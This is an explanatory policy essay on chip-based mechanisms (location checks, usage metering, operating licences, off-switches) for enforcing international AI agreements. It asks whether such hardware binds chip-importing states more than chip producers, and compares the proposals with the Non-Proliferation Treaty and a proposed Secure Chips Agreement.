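# Do Hardware-Based AI Commitments Bind Chip-Importing States More Than Chip-Producing States?

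## How a chip can hold a state to an agreement

Researchers and campaign groups have proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) that would be enforced partly through computer hardware. The chips that train and run large AI models would have built-in functions, some to report where a chip is or how much work it does, and others to slow or stop a chip that lacks a current permission. A state that left such an agreement would lose computing power (compute). No treaty uses these functions today, and most of them do not yet exist in a form that a treaty could rely on. One objection to the proposals is that a state that buys its chips abroad would lose much by leaving, while a state that can make new chips without the functions might lose little.

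### AI chips and their owners

An AI chip is a processor designed for training or running large AI models in data centres. The best known is the H100 from the American company Nvidia; Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure to argue that rules aimed at these chips would affect little else.

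Large AI systems need many chips because developers improve them largely by adding computation. A neural network improves fairly predictably with more computation, data and adjustable values, a pattern called a scaling law. O'Gara and colleagues report that the computation in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the last decade. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations. At about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, one chip would need some 3,000 years to complete a run of that size, and 100,000 chips would need less than two weeks. Developers therefore use very fast connections to join chips into clusters of roughly that size.

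The world's stock of AI chips is often given as 20.2 million. This figure is more likely a measure of capacity than a number of chips, since it matches the research group Epoch AI's total in H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) takes the figure from Epoch AI but presents it as a number of frontier chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts each chip according to its peak speed relative to an H100, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

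The stock has grown a good deal since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, cited another Epoch AI estimate, from July, that just over 60 very large data centres held the equivalent of 12 million H100s, about 27% of the world's deployed compute. That would put the world total near 44 million H100 equivalents, but this is a rough estimate at best because the 60 include sites still under construction.

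American companies own most of this compute. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). For a treaty between states, where the chips are located matters at least as much as the owner's nationality. Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of all AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. All other states share the remaining 18% or so.

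### Reporting, proving and restricting

A hardware mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or its enclosure that reports on the chip's use or location, or limits what the chip can do. Such functions are common in other products. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the iPhone, which uses them to block unauthorised applications. The paper also cites a bad precedent, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which contained a back door to users' private data. In an AI agreement, hardware mechanisms could serve three purposes.

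Reporting means giving other parties basic facts about a chip, chiefly its location and the amount of computation it performs. To verify location, a server at a known place usually sends the chip a challenge over the internet. The chip signs its reply with a secret key unique to it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between chip and server, and using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. A slow reply only makes that area larger. To measure computation, the chip needs a meter. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory transfers and power, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the firmware.

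A state can go further and prove what its chips computed. Suppose it declares that a cluster trained a model below an agreed size and ran certain safety tests on it. Other states want evidence, but the developer does not want to show them the model or the data. One method is attestation, in which a protected area of the chip measures the running program and signs the record, and an outside verifier checks the signature. Another is proof of training, in which the developer saves snapshots of the model at intervals during training, and the verifier reruns a few of the stretches between them to check whether the declared computation leads from one snapshot to the next.

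Restricting a chip makes it do less, or nothing, unless certain conditions hold. One version caps how many chips can exchange data at high speed, which keeps an owner from assembling a cluster large enough for frontier training. An off-switch disables the chip altogether. An operating licence is a signed digital permission that the chip must renew to keep working at full capacity.

James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), that could do all three jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes its main part as a "guarantee processor" that shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and data transfer in and out. It could count operations, sign records of what the chip did, and enforce licences. If someone forces the enclosure open, the unit erases its secret keys and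 can permanently disable the chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has yet built one and tested it against physical attack, and it is still unclear how much it would slow the chip.

### One chip and its licence

O'Gara and colleagues describe how a licence would work, drawing on an earlier design by Petrie. Before a chip leaves the factory for a data centre in a state that imports all its chips, the manufacturer writes a device number and the licence issuer's public key into memory that nobody can alter afterwards. Only the issuer holds the matching private key, called the signing key. The public key lets the chip check a signature but not produce one.

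Once the data centre has installed the chip, its operator asks for a licence. The issuer signs a small file containing the chip's device number, a serial number for the licence and the amount of work it permits. The chip then runs three checks. The signature must match the stored public key, which rules out forgeries. The device number must be the chip's own, so that a licence for one chip cannot unlock others. The serial number must be higher than the last licence's, so that the operator cannot reuse an old one.

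The chip now runs at full speed while a meter counts down the allowance. The meter could track energy, data transfers or arithmetic operations. Petrie prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor, because they are relatively easy to count, hard to falsify and a fair proxy for the operations used in training. Between renewals, the chip needs no contact with the issuer. When the allowance runs low, the operator applies for the next licence, and the issuer can attach conditions, such as requiring that the chip has recently passed a location check.

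The issuer can refuse simply by not sending a new file. The meter then reaches zero and the chip throttles itself. In a version from the research organisation RAND, which Ansari describes, the chip falls to 1% of its performance. In Petrie's version, thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each shut off the circuit they guard, and the chip stops functioning. In a milder commercial example, Intel sells some processors with features that stay locked until the customer buys a licence.

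The amount of work each licence covers involves a trade-off. Small allowances let the issuer cut chips off quickly, but the operator must constantly renew licences, across hundreds of thousands of chips in a large cluster. Large allowances require fewer renewals but delay any cutoff. Because an allowance measured in work does not run out while a chip is idle, a state that planned to leave the agreement could save some up.

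### Exit cost

Most arms control treaties let their members leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. States stay partly because of what they would lose by leaving. Under an ordinary treaty, a state that leaves damages trust and may face sanctions or an arms race with its former partners. These consequences all depend on other governments, which have to agree on a response after the state leaves and then sustain it.

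Inspection does not solve this. Koopmanschap and Barten propose gathering all AI chips in monitored facilities, where supervisors could cut the power as a last resort. This may well be a dependable check on a member state, but a state that withdraws can send the inspectors home and turn the power back on.

With operating licences, a state that leaves the agreement loses computing power by default, so other governments do not have to agree on a punishment. Suppose a state with 100,000 licensed chips leaves. The issuer stops renewing the licences, and under the RAND scheme the state soon has the working equivalent of 1,000 chips. It would lose more than the ability to train new models, because the same chips also run the models that people and firms use every day. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the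 AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The main attraction for designers is that the state knows beforehand what it would lose, so the issuer may never have to carry out the threat.

How much a state loses depends on how soon it can replace its chips, which is why it matters so much who can make them. The loss also depends on who holds the signing key, because the holder can refuse a licence even to a state that has kept every promise.

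Ansari argues that the hardware should make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and, if a state tampers with its own chips, leave traces that an inspector can find. It does not have to be tamper-proof. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which aims to detect the diversion of nuclear material and cannot physically prevent it. This standard fits reporting and proving, where the fear is that a member will cheat in secret. It fits exit cost less well, because a state that has openly withdrawn does not care whether it leaves traces. Only the labour of freeing every chip still holds it. Ansari judges that even a capable state could not economically take apart thousands of chips one by one, but O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security has mostly served to protect the user, and here the user may be the attacker.

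### How ready the mechanisms are

In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms into four levels of readiness. The most ready can be deployed now. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to construction. Ansari rated the mechanisms described above as follows.

| Function | Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
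|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Location verification by timed signals, in software | Near-term |
| Reporting | Count of operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proving | Attestation of a declared workload | Requires R&D |
| Proving | Proof of training from saved snapshots | Requires R&D |
| Restricting | Operating licence enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Restricting | Off-switch | Requires R&D |

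Location verification is further along because it can use security features that the H100 already has. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers for it would cost less than $1 million over several years. But in October 2026, Tavenner (2026) was still asking in *Should We Track AI Chips?* how viable and costly such checks would be as a tool against smuggling. Attestation has a scaling problem because the GPU versions that Ansari reviewed covered one chip at a time, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

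Ansari identifies six mechanisms as the core of a treaty. Four (metering, proof of training, FlexHEG records and off-switches) depend on functions in or around the chip and require R&D. The other two, on-site inspection and control of the chipmaking supply chain, could start soon and need nothing inside the chip. Ansari rates a scheme in which several governments must jointly approve a large training run as speculative. Ansari based these ratings on published work, without a panel of experts, and chip companies or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have said. Specialists also disagree. Petrie and colleagues express confidence in their design, while Girish Sastry and colleagues, in an earlier study that Ansari cites, called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

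Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, none of which has yet been adopted. Four already include off-switches, three include operating licences, and six have at least one of the two. Seven provide for on-site inspectors.

Time is the other constraint. Ansari adopts an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely. If work began in April 2026, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Requiring the mechanisms is possible because chipmaking is now concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode at some point between about 2032 and 2036.

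Most chips now in data centres could not be upgraded to the stronger versions, because a software update cannot add a tamper-resistant enclosure. This may matter less if computing capacity keeps growing quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, today's chips would make up less than 3% of it after four years. If it only doubled each year, they would make up about 6%. But Epoch AI sees no guarantee that spending on chips will keep growing fast after 2026, and if that growth stalled, a state could rely on its old, unlicensed chips for much longer.

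## The argument that importers are bound and producers are not

An operating licence works only on chips that contain the circuits to check it. A state with its own chip industry can leave an agreement and make new chips without those circuits, but a state that imports its chips has to find someone willing to sell it unrestricted ones, probably against the wishes of the agreement's remaining members.

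Supporters of such agreements concede this point. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how states could use FlexHEG devices to hold one another to rules on AI, but they write that no mechanism would stop a country that can produce its own chips from making them without the protections. The signatures that govern a chip's rules do not give anyone control over a fab. States would therefore have to keep negotiating which chips need the protections for as long as the agreement lasted.

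### Gradual exit

How much this matters depends on the kind of agreement. In what Aarne and Petrie call a verification-based agreement, chips only provide evidence of whether members are complying. Any member, whether or not it makes chips, can stop cooperating at any time, and the hardware does not prevent or penalize this. The other members have to respond by ordinary means, such as refusing to sell it more chips, which mainly hurts states that import them.

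In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and members can change the rules only if all or most of them sign the change. A member can't lift the restrictions on its existing chips just by announcing that it has left. A producer can get out by going back to making unprotected chips, but Aarne and Petrie argue that this would be gradual and would give other states "a chance to react".

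They also offer a simple model for judging what that chance is worth, in which two rival powers decide whether to keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each of them, winning an AI race is worth W, and both losing the race and a catastrophe are worth 0. Let p be the probability that an open race ends in catastrophe, and q the probability that the first power to leave wins if there is no catastrophe. Leaving is the better choice only when W × (1 − p) × q is greater than 1. With W at 1.5 and p at 10%, q has to exceed about 74%. If the exit is detected quickly, q stays nearer to 50%, because the rival starts racing too. The threshold is sensitive to W, however, and falls to about 56% if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement.

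Both players in this model are powers that could win the race. A small importer has almost no chance of winning and would more likely leave the agreement because it objected to the terms. The hardware would then most tightly bind the states whose departure worries the others least. Still, an importer's departure could matter. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They expect that a halt by those two alone, without global enforcement, would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years.

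### Keys and replacement chips

A state loses less by leaving if it controls the signing keys for its chips or can replace chips that are disabled. States that have one of these advantages often have the other, but not always. A state with no chip industry that held the only keys to its own chips would lose no compute on the day it left, although suppliers could refuse to sell it more. A state with large fabs whose data centres ran on foreign-licensed chips would lose nearly all its compute at first and then rebuild.

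Designers can choose who holds the keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first part of the series that includes Aarne and Petrie's report, allows for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to set and update the rules. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes remote enforcement through certificates signed by "a counterparty". The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let an Executive Council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The Council would initially consist of the United States and China but could later admit other members. Some designers would share the keys more widely.

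A state without a key to sign updates could lose its compute quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each update to a chip's rules might last three months, after which the chip locks down unless it receives a new one. They also describe a scenario in which a state that holds a key gets around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for anyone else's. Unless the design guards against this, its rivals' chips would stop working while its own kept running.

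Ansari argues that remote disablement would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over a layer of critical infrastructure. This would give them "asymmetric geopolitical leverage", and importers will resist it. Ansari rates the political feasibility of remote disablement as speculative and doubts that better engineering alone can remove the objection. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a poor precedent because it works with its members' consent and has no power to switch off their reactors remotely.

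Ansari's point is mainly about whether importers would join at all, since the losses from leaving can't bind a state that never joins. Staying out could also hurt a state, because under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a non-member could expect a refusal whenever it tried to buy AI chips.

American critics have raised a similar worry about export controls. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) warned that foreign customers would fear that the US government could unilaterally shut down their computing clusters. It added that American policymakers would be outraged if a foreign government tried the same with products used in the United States. The think tank was also defending American chipmakers' sales, but its comparison holds regardless of motive.

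Since then, the United States has cut off foreign users of AI by restricting models, not chips. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers in allied countries lost access without warning, and the more widely used model did not return abroad until 1 July.

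The order does not test any hardware mechanism, but it makes the importers' fear easier to understand. The government had published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to keep a fallback of data centres under their own control, running open-weight models, which anyone can download. This fallback would have helped in June, but it would help much less if its chips needed a licence from abroad, because the issuer could then shut it down too.

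### How long recovery takes

Suppose a state holds S chips, a share f of them stops working when it leaves, and it can then obtain r unrestricted chips a year. It will take fS/r years to return to its original number of working chips. This formula separates the effect of the keys, f, from the effect of replacement, r.

The figures below are illustrative and do not describe any real state. In each case, other parties hold the keys and every chip needs a licence, so f is 1.

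| Illustrative state | Chips held (S) | Unrestricted chips a year (r) | Stock regained after one year | Time to full recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full producer | 10 million | 5 million | 50% | 2 years |
| Partial producer | 1 million | 100,000 | 10% | 10 years |
| Importer | 500,000 | 10,000 | 2% | 50 years |

On the first day, the full producer loses 20 times as many chips as the importer, so the agreement does bind it to some extent. The two states differ in how long the loss lasts. Even a two-year loss could set the producer back. If the other states doubled their capacity every year during that time, the producer's restored stock would be a quarter as large relative to theirs as it was before.

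The partial producer is much closer to the importer than to the full producer. Aarne and Petrie note that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, so the full producer in the top row does not exist yet, and real producers fall somewhere below it.

A state that controls the keys can renew its own licences, so its f is 0 and it loses nothing, however few chips it can make or buy. Old chips without the mechanism also reduce a state's loss, but by less. If half of the importer's chips predated the agreement, it would keep those 250,000 chips and need 25 years to replace the rest. Every member's exit cost would therefore be low in the early years of an agreement and rise as licensed chips replaced the old ones.

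The formula also helps explain why the draft by Scher and colleagues treats AI chips and chipmaking machines differently. Members could normally expect approval to buy chips, but they would need the consensus of the Executive Council to buy the machines. The Council would weigh the risk that the buyer might later withdraw, because Scher and colleagues worry about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Selling a state licensed chips raises S and gives it more to lose, whereas selling it chipmaking machines raises r and shortens its recovery.

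### What a rival supplier changes

The importer would take 50 years to recover only if it could find no more than 10,000 unrestricted chips a year. If a supplier outside the agreement sold it 100,000 a year, it would recover in five years. At 250,000 a year, it would recover in two, as fast as the full producer. Those 250,000 chips are only 5% of what the full producer makes in a year. One large producer outside the agreement could therefore let a small importer recover quickly by selling it a small share of its output.

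A hardware-based agreement binds importers tightly only if every large producer has joined and refuses to supply states that leave. The draft by Scher and colleagues tries to arrange this by putting the United States and China jointly in charge and presuming that members will refuse sales to outsiders. An agreement that left out a major producer would bind importers much less, although they differ widely in the alternatives open to them. A new supplier might also keep its own signing keys, in which case the importer would depend on that supplier instead.

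Importers might also look for alternatives long before they thought of leaving. Woodward and Rogoyski give the example of satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. China, Russia and even Europe, an American ally, responded by spending tens of billions of dollars on their own navigation systems. A foreign-held signing key would give importers a similar reason to seek another source of chips, and any importer that found one could leave more easily.

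Advanced chips may be harder to duplicate than navigation satellites. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves conclude that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier AI. But to weaken a licence's hold on it, a state needs only enough adequate chips to keep its most important services running, not frontier AI.

### Stockpiling before an exit

The formula measures recovery time from the day a state leaves, but a producer can start setting aside unrestricted chips before then. If it has already set aside K chips, full recovery takes (fS − K)/r years. Suppose the full producer secretly diverts a fifth of its output, 1 million chips a year, for three years. On the day it announces its exit, it has 3 million working chips, 30% of its former stock, and needs another 1.4 years to replace the rest.

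An importer that set aside its 10,000 chips a year over the same period would have 30,000, or 6% of its former stock. They would also be harder to hide, because the foreign company that sold them has a record of the sale. Saving up unused licence allowances would give the importer some time but no new chips.

This weakens the argument that a producer's gradual exit gives others time to react. They can react only once they notice the exit, and by then much of it may be over. Aarne and Petrie list secretly making unprotected chips and stockpiling legal ones among the ways to defeat the system. To counter this, they propose registering fabs and chipmaking machines and inspecting them at random, with intelligence agencies looking for whatever the inspectors miss.

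Other proposals also rely on supply-chain controls. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that on-chip location checks depend on securing the supply chain, so that new chips contain the right mechanisms and resist tampering. The later draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips made each year, partly to prevent stockpiling before a withdrawal. Nobody has yet tried these measures on a large chip industry, and it is unclear whether inspectors would notice if a fifth of its output went missing.

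The design of the mechanism also affects how fast a producer could switch to making chips without it. A manufacturer could presumably leave out FlexHEG's processor and enclosure without redesigning the AI chip. Petrie's security blocks are part of the chip, so a producer would probably need to prepare a new design first. It could do that work in secret, without making any chips, while still a member in good standing.

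### What the formula leaves out

AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so the importer would never recover at 10,000 a year. The formula leaves this out, along with the time it takes to build new fabs and several pressures unrelated to licences.

Sanctions could bind a producer more firmly than the chips do. Woodward and Rogoyski note that even the United States and China rely on foreign chokepoints, including advanced lithography (the printing of circuits onto silicon) and fabrication in Taiwan. If sanctions halved the full producer's output to 2.5 million chips a year, its recovery would take four years instead of two. But sanctions depend on other governments continuing to agree to them, and automatic licences were meant to remove the need for that agreement.

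Cloud access matters most to importers. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power remotely, so that the chips stay in a few large data centres that governments can track. A state that rents its compute has few chips of its own for anyone to disable, but its provider can close the account without any special hardware. A state that lost its own chips could try to rent replacements abroad, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban such rentals to outsiders if necessary.

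Software would slow the importer's recovery further. Programs written for one company's chips often need substantial rework before they run well on another's, so 250,000 chips from a rival supplier might at first do less computing than the same number of old chips.

Concern for reputation partly restrains producer states, because one that disabled a customer's chips would give all its other customers a reason to buy elsewhere. Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar point about AI models. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes cutting off foreign users commercially unattractive. Even so, they observe that the June order overrode that commercial interest.

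## The case for a two-class agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Some advocates of AI agreements accept that importers would have heavier duties than producers, but think an unequal treaty is worth having if it reduces the danger and gives importers something in return. Their usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by Aaron Scher on a possible AI treaty, explains that under the nuclear bargain, the states that had nuclear weapons kept them, and the rest agreed to go without in return for access to nuclear power. CNAS (2024) recommended the same model for AI, with wide sharing of the benefits and control over the key inputs.

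Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, call their version "NPT+". A small club of powers would agree not to spread advanced AI beyond its members and would set norms for using it among themselves. States outside the club would receive economic help, and perhaps remote access to the club's AI models.

Their argument is largely about feasibility. Great powers have never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out in smaller states. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban them for every member, but armies had other weapons that could serve many of the same purposes. If AI has no substitute, a treaty that required equal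 restraint from the United States and China might never be agreed. NPT+ would let both build as much AI infrastructure as they liked, so it would also need less inspection.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call this kind of agreement the only multilateral option with a strong historical precedent, but they are less sure it would work as well for AI as it has for nuclear weapons. They think it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or an international monopoly is the most feasible.

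The case for an importer to join is harder to make. A small state gets most of the added safety whether it joins or not, because the danger falls once the leading powers and most other buyers have accepted the rules. Its decision therefore depends mainly on whether the other benefits of membership outweigh the duties. So the proposals either offer members something that outsiders cannot have or penalise states that stay out, and the NPT does some of both.

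### How the NPT divides its members

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature eighteen months after that date, and because the date is fixed, no state can qualify later by building weapons. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Liou counts 186 other members in *Legally bound*.

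Articles I and II give the two groups different duties. The five nuclear-weapon states may not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them, but Article I does not stop them from building more or helping one another to do so. The other members may not make, receive or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

The first paragraph of Article III obliges only the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, on all their peaceful nuclear material. The second paragraph prohibits every member from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will cover the material. It does not require safeguards on uranium shipped to France, because France is one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

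In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, and those able to help should do so with particular regard to developing regions. The article sets no quantity, price or deadline, so a state that failed to obtain a reactor would struggle to prove a breach. Article V, which covers the peaceful use of nuclear explosions, is more concrete. It requires the charge to non-nuclear-weapon states to be as low as possible and to exclude research and development costs.

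Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It is the main promise the five nuclear-weapon states make about their own arsenals, and it sets no fixed date and provides for no inspections. Much of the dispute over the treaty's record is about whether they have kept it.

The five nuclear-weapon states also have more control over changes to the treaty. Under Article VIII, an amendment needs the approval of a majority of all members, including all five and every member then on the IAEA's board. Even then, it applies only to states that ratify it.

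All members, however, have the same right to leave. Article X requires a departing state to explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, but does not require it to return reactors or material it acquired as a member. In 1995 the members extended the NPT indefinitely, so the division between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states has no expiry date.

### Comprehensive and voluntary safeguards

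A non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares all nuclear material in its peaceful activities and the IAEA must verify that none of it goes into weapons. In May 2023, 182 states had such agreements, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. About 100 of them also had a small quantities protocol, which reduces the burden on states with little or no nuclear material. In practice, inspections therefore fall most heavily on states that have a nuclear industry but no recognised right to nuclear weapons.

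Many states have accepted more than a comprehensive agreement requires. Liou reports that 135 of the 181 states with such agreements in 2022 also had an additional protocol in force. The protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and lets them look at research that involves no nuclear material.

The NPT does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to have a safeguards agreement, as the Arms Control Association points out, but all five have signed voluntary offers. Each state gives the IAEA a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to safeguard. It safeguards few facilities under these agreements. For 2022, Hiroshima for Peace lists one storage facility in the United States and one in Russia, a power reactor and an enrichment plant in China, and three facilities each in France and the United Kingdom. Each state can also withdraw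 material from safeguards under the terms of its agreement.

The five nuclear-weapon states also have additional protocols, and some of their duties mirror those of the other members (Adams, 2017, *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements*). The chief difference is that they choose what to offer for inspection. If an AI treaty copied this arrangement, an importer would declare every AI chip on its territory, while a producer would choose a few data centres for inspection.

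### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield wrote in September 2024 and posted in 2025, proposes an "NPT for AI" with two linked parts. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state whose regulation the agency had not certified.

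Belfield takes the trade rule from Article III of the NPT. To be certified, a state would have to regulate frontier AI to the agency's standards and track its advanced chips. A state that failed to do either could regain access by correcting the fault.

Belfield argues that chips suit such a rule better than nuclear goods do. Each dual-use item that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would need to participate actively. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a buyer cannot simply stock up and then ignore the rules. Belfield would build the agreement in four phases.

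1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identifier, and a registry records who holds it from the factory to its destruction. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start one.
2. Suppliers keep a chain of custody, so that the last recorded holder answers for a missing chip. Auditors make random checks at suppliers and data centres.
3. Members require security functions in the chips themselves. These could include location verification, limits on networking, approval of large training runs by several parties, and remote enforcement through signed certificates.
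4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency's system. The purpose is to prevent "compute havens", which would attract AI developers with weak rules as tax havens attract money.

The random audits in the second phase could be small. If a smuggler had diverted 100,000 chips from a registry of 10 million (1%), a random check of 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. This assumes that auditors can enter every data centre on the list and tell a registered chip from a substitute.

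The first two phases need no new hardware mechanism, so an import ban could begin before anyone had built a reliable off-switch. Belfield describes remote enforcement mainly as a way to disable smuggled chips, but the same certificates could technically also disable chips that a state had bought legally before losing its certification.

Belfield also assumed that American export controls, which he saw as the agreement's foundation, would strengthen with bipartisan support. Policy has since been less steady. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, recounts that in January 2025 the United States introduced a worldwide licensing system with national limits on computing power, then withdrew it in May. That August it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15% of the revenue. An importer could reasonably conclude that access to chips may depend on payment or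 politics as well as safety standards.

### The two agreements clause by clause

| Subject | NPT | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Membership classes | Five states that exploded a device before 1967, and all others (Article IX) | No permanent classes; the agency certifies a state or does not |
| Duty not to spread the technology | The five may not transfer weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them (I) | Members may not export large quantities of advanced chips to uncertified states |
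| Duty not to acquire it | All other members give up nuclear weapons (II) | No state has to give up frontier AI or chipmaking |
| Inspection | Compulsory for all but the five (III.1) | The same standards and monitoring for all members |
| Condition on trade | Safeguards on supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states (III.2) | Certification of the buyer's AI regulation |
| Return for importers | Peaceful nuclear energy and technical exchange (IV) | Chip imports, plus help with skills, computing infrastructure and public projects |
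| Restraint by the leading states | Good-faith negotiations on disarmament (VI) | No equivalent |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice (X) | No withdrawal procedure; uncertified states lose further imports |

The two agreements are most similar in their trade rules and differ most in what they forbid. An NPT member without nuclear weapons must forgo them permanently, whereas a certified member of the Secure Chips Agreement could train a frontier model if it met the agency's standards. Belfield's proposal is therefore less restrictive for importers than its nickname suggests.

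The leading states would promise nothing comparable to disarmament. Belfield wants the agency to promote frontier development and make it safe, and he separately discusses a joint project in which the United States and its allies would conduct the largest training runs. Importers would have no clause to cite if the gap between them and the leaders kept growing. Nuclear disarmament may be a poor guide, since states want AI for peaceful purposes too. A commitment by the leaders to limit their own most dangerous training runs would be a closer equivalent.

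Hardware enforcement would also change how amendments bind importers. Under Article VIII of the NPT, a state can refuse to ratify an amendment and carry on under the old text. If chips enforced the rules, an update signed by the required group of key holders would take effect on an importer's machines even if the importer had voted against it. To keep the protection of Article VIII, an importer would need a veto over updates, or at least a guarantee that its chips would keep working under the old rules.

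At least one draft treaty borrows from the NPT without keeping its two classes of states. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) explains that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues models its first article on Article I of the NPT. But the treaty would ban every signatory, including the states that lead in AI, from developing superintelligence. Signatories would not have to enforce the ban on non-signatories, but they would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to do so.

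### Who loses when a member breaks the rules

The Secure Chips Agreement is formally more equal than the NPT. The United States would have to meet the same standards as Brazil, and no state could choose which of its facilities the agency checks. But Belfield's penalty for failing those checks is unequal, because a ban on importing advanced chips hurts only states that need to import them.

An importer that lost its certification before any chips contained an off-switch could keep running its existing data centres but could not buy more chips. If total capacity in the rest of the world doubled every year, the importer's capacity relative to everyone else's would fall to an eighth of its former level after three years. It would fall faster if the importer's chips wore out. A state that could make all its own chips would lose nothing from a ban on buying them, even if it had broken the same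 rule.

No exporter is fully self-sufficient. Because American companies depend on foreign suppliers, Taiwan or the Netherlands could in principle enforce an import ban against the United States. The agreement could therefore bind exporters as well, if each were willing to cut off a partner that broke the rules.

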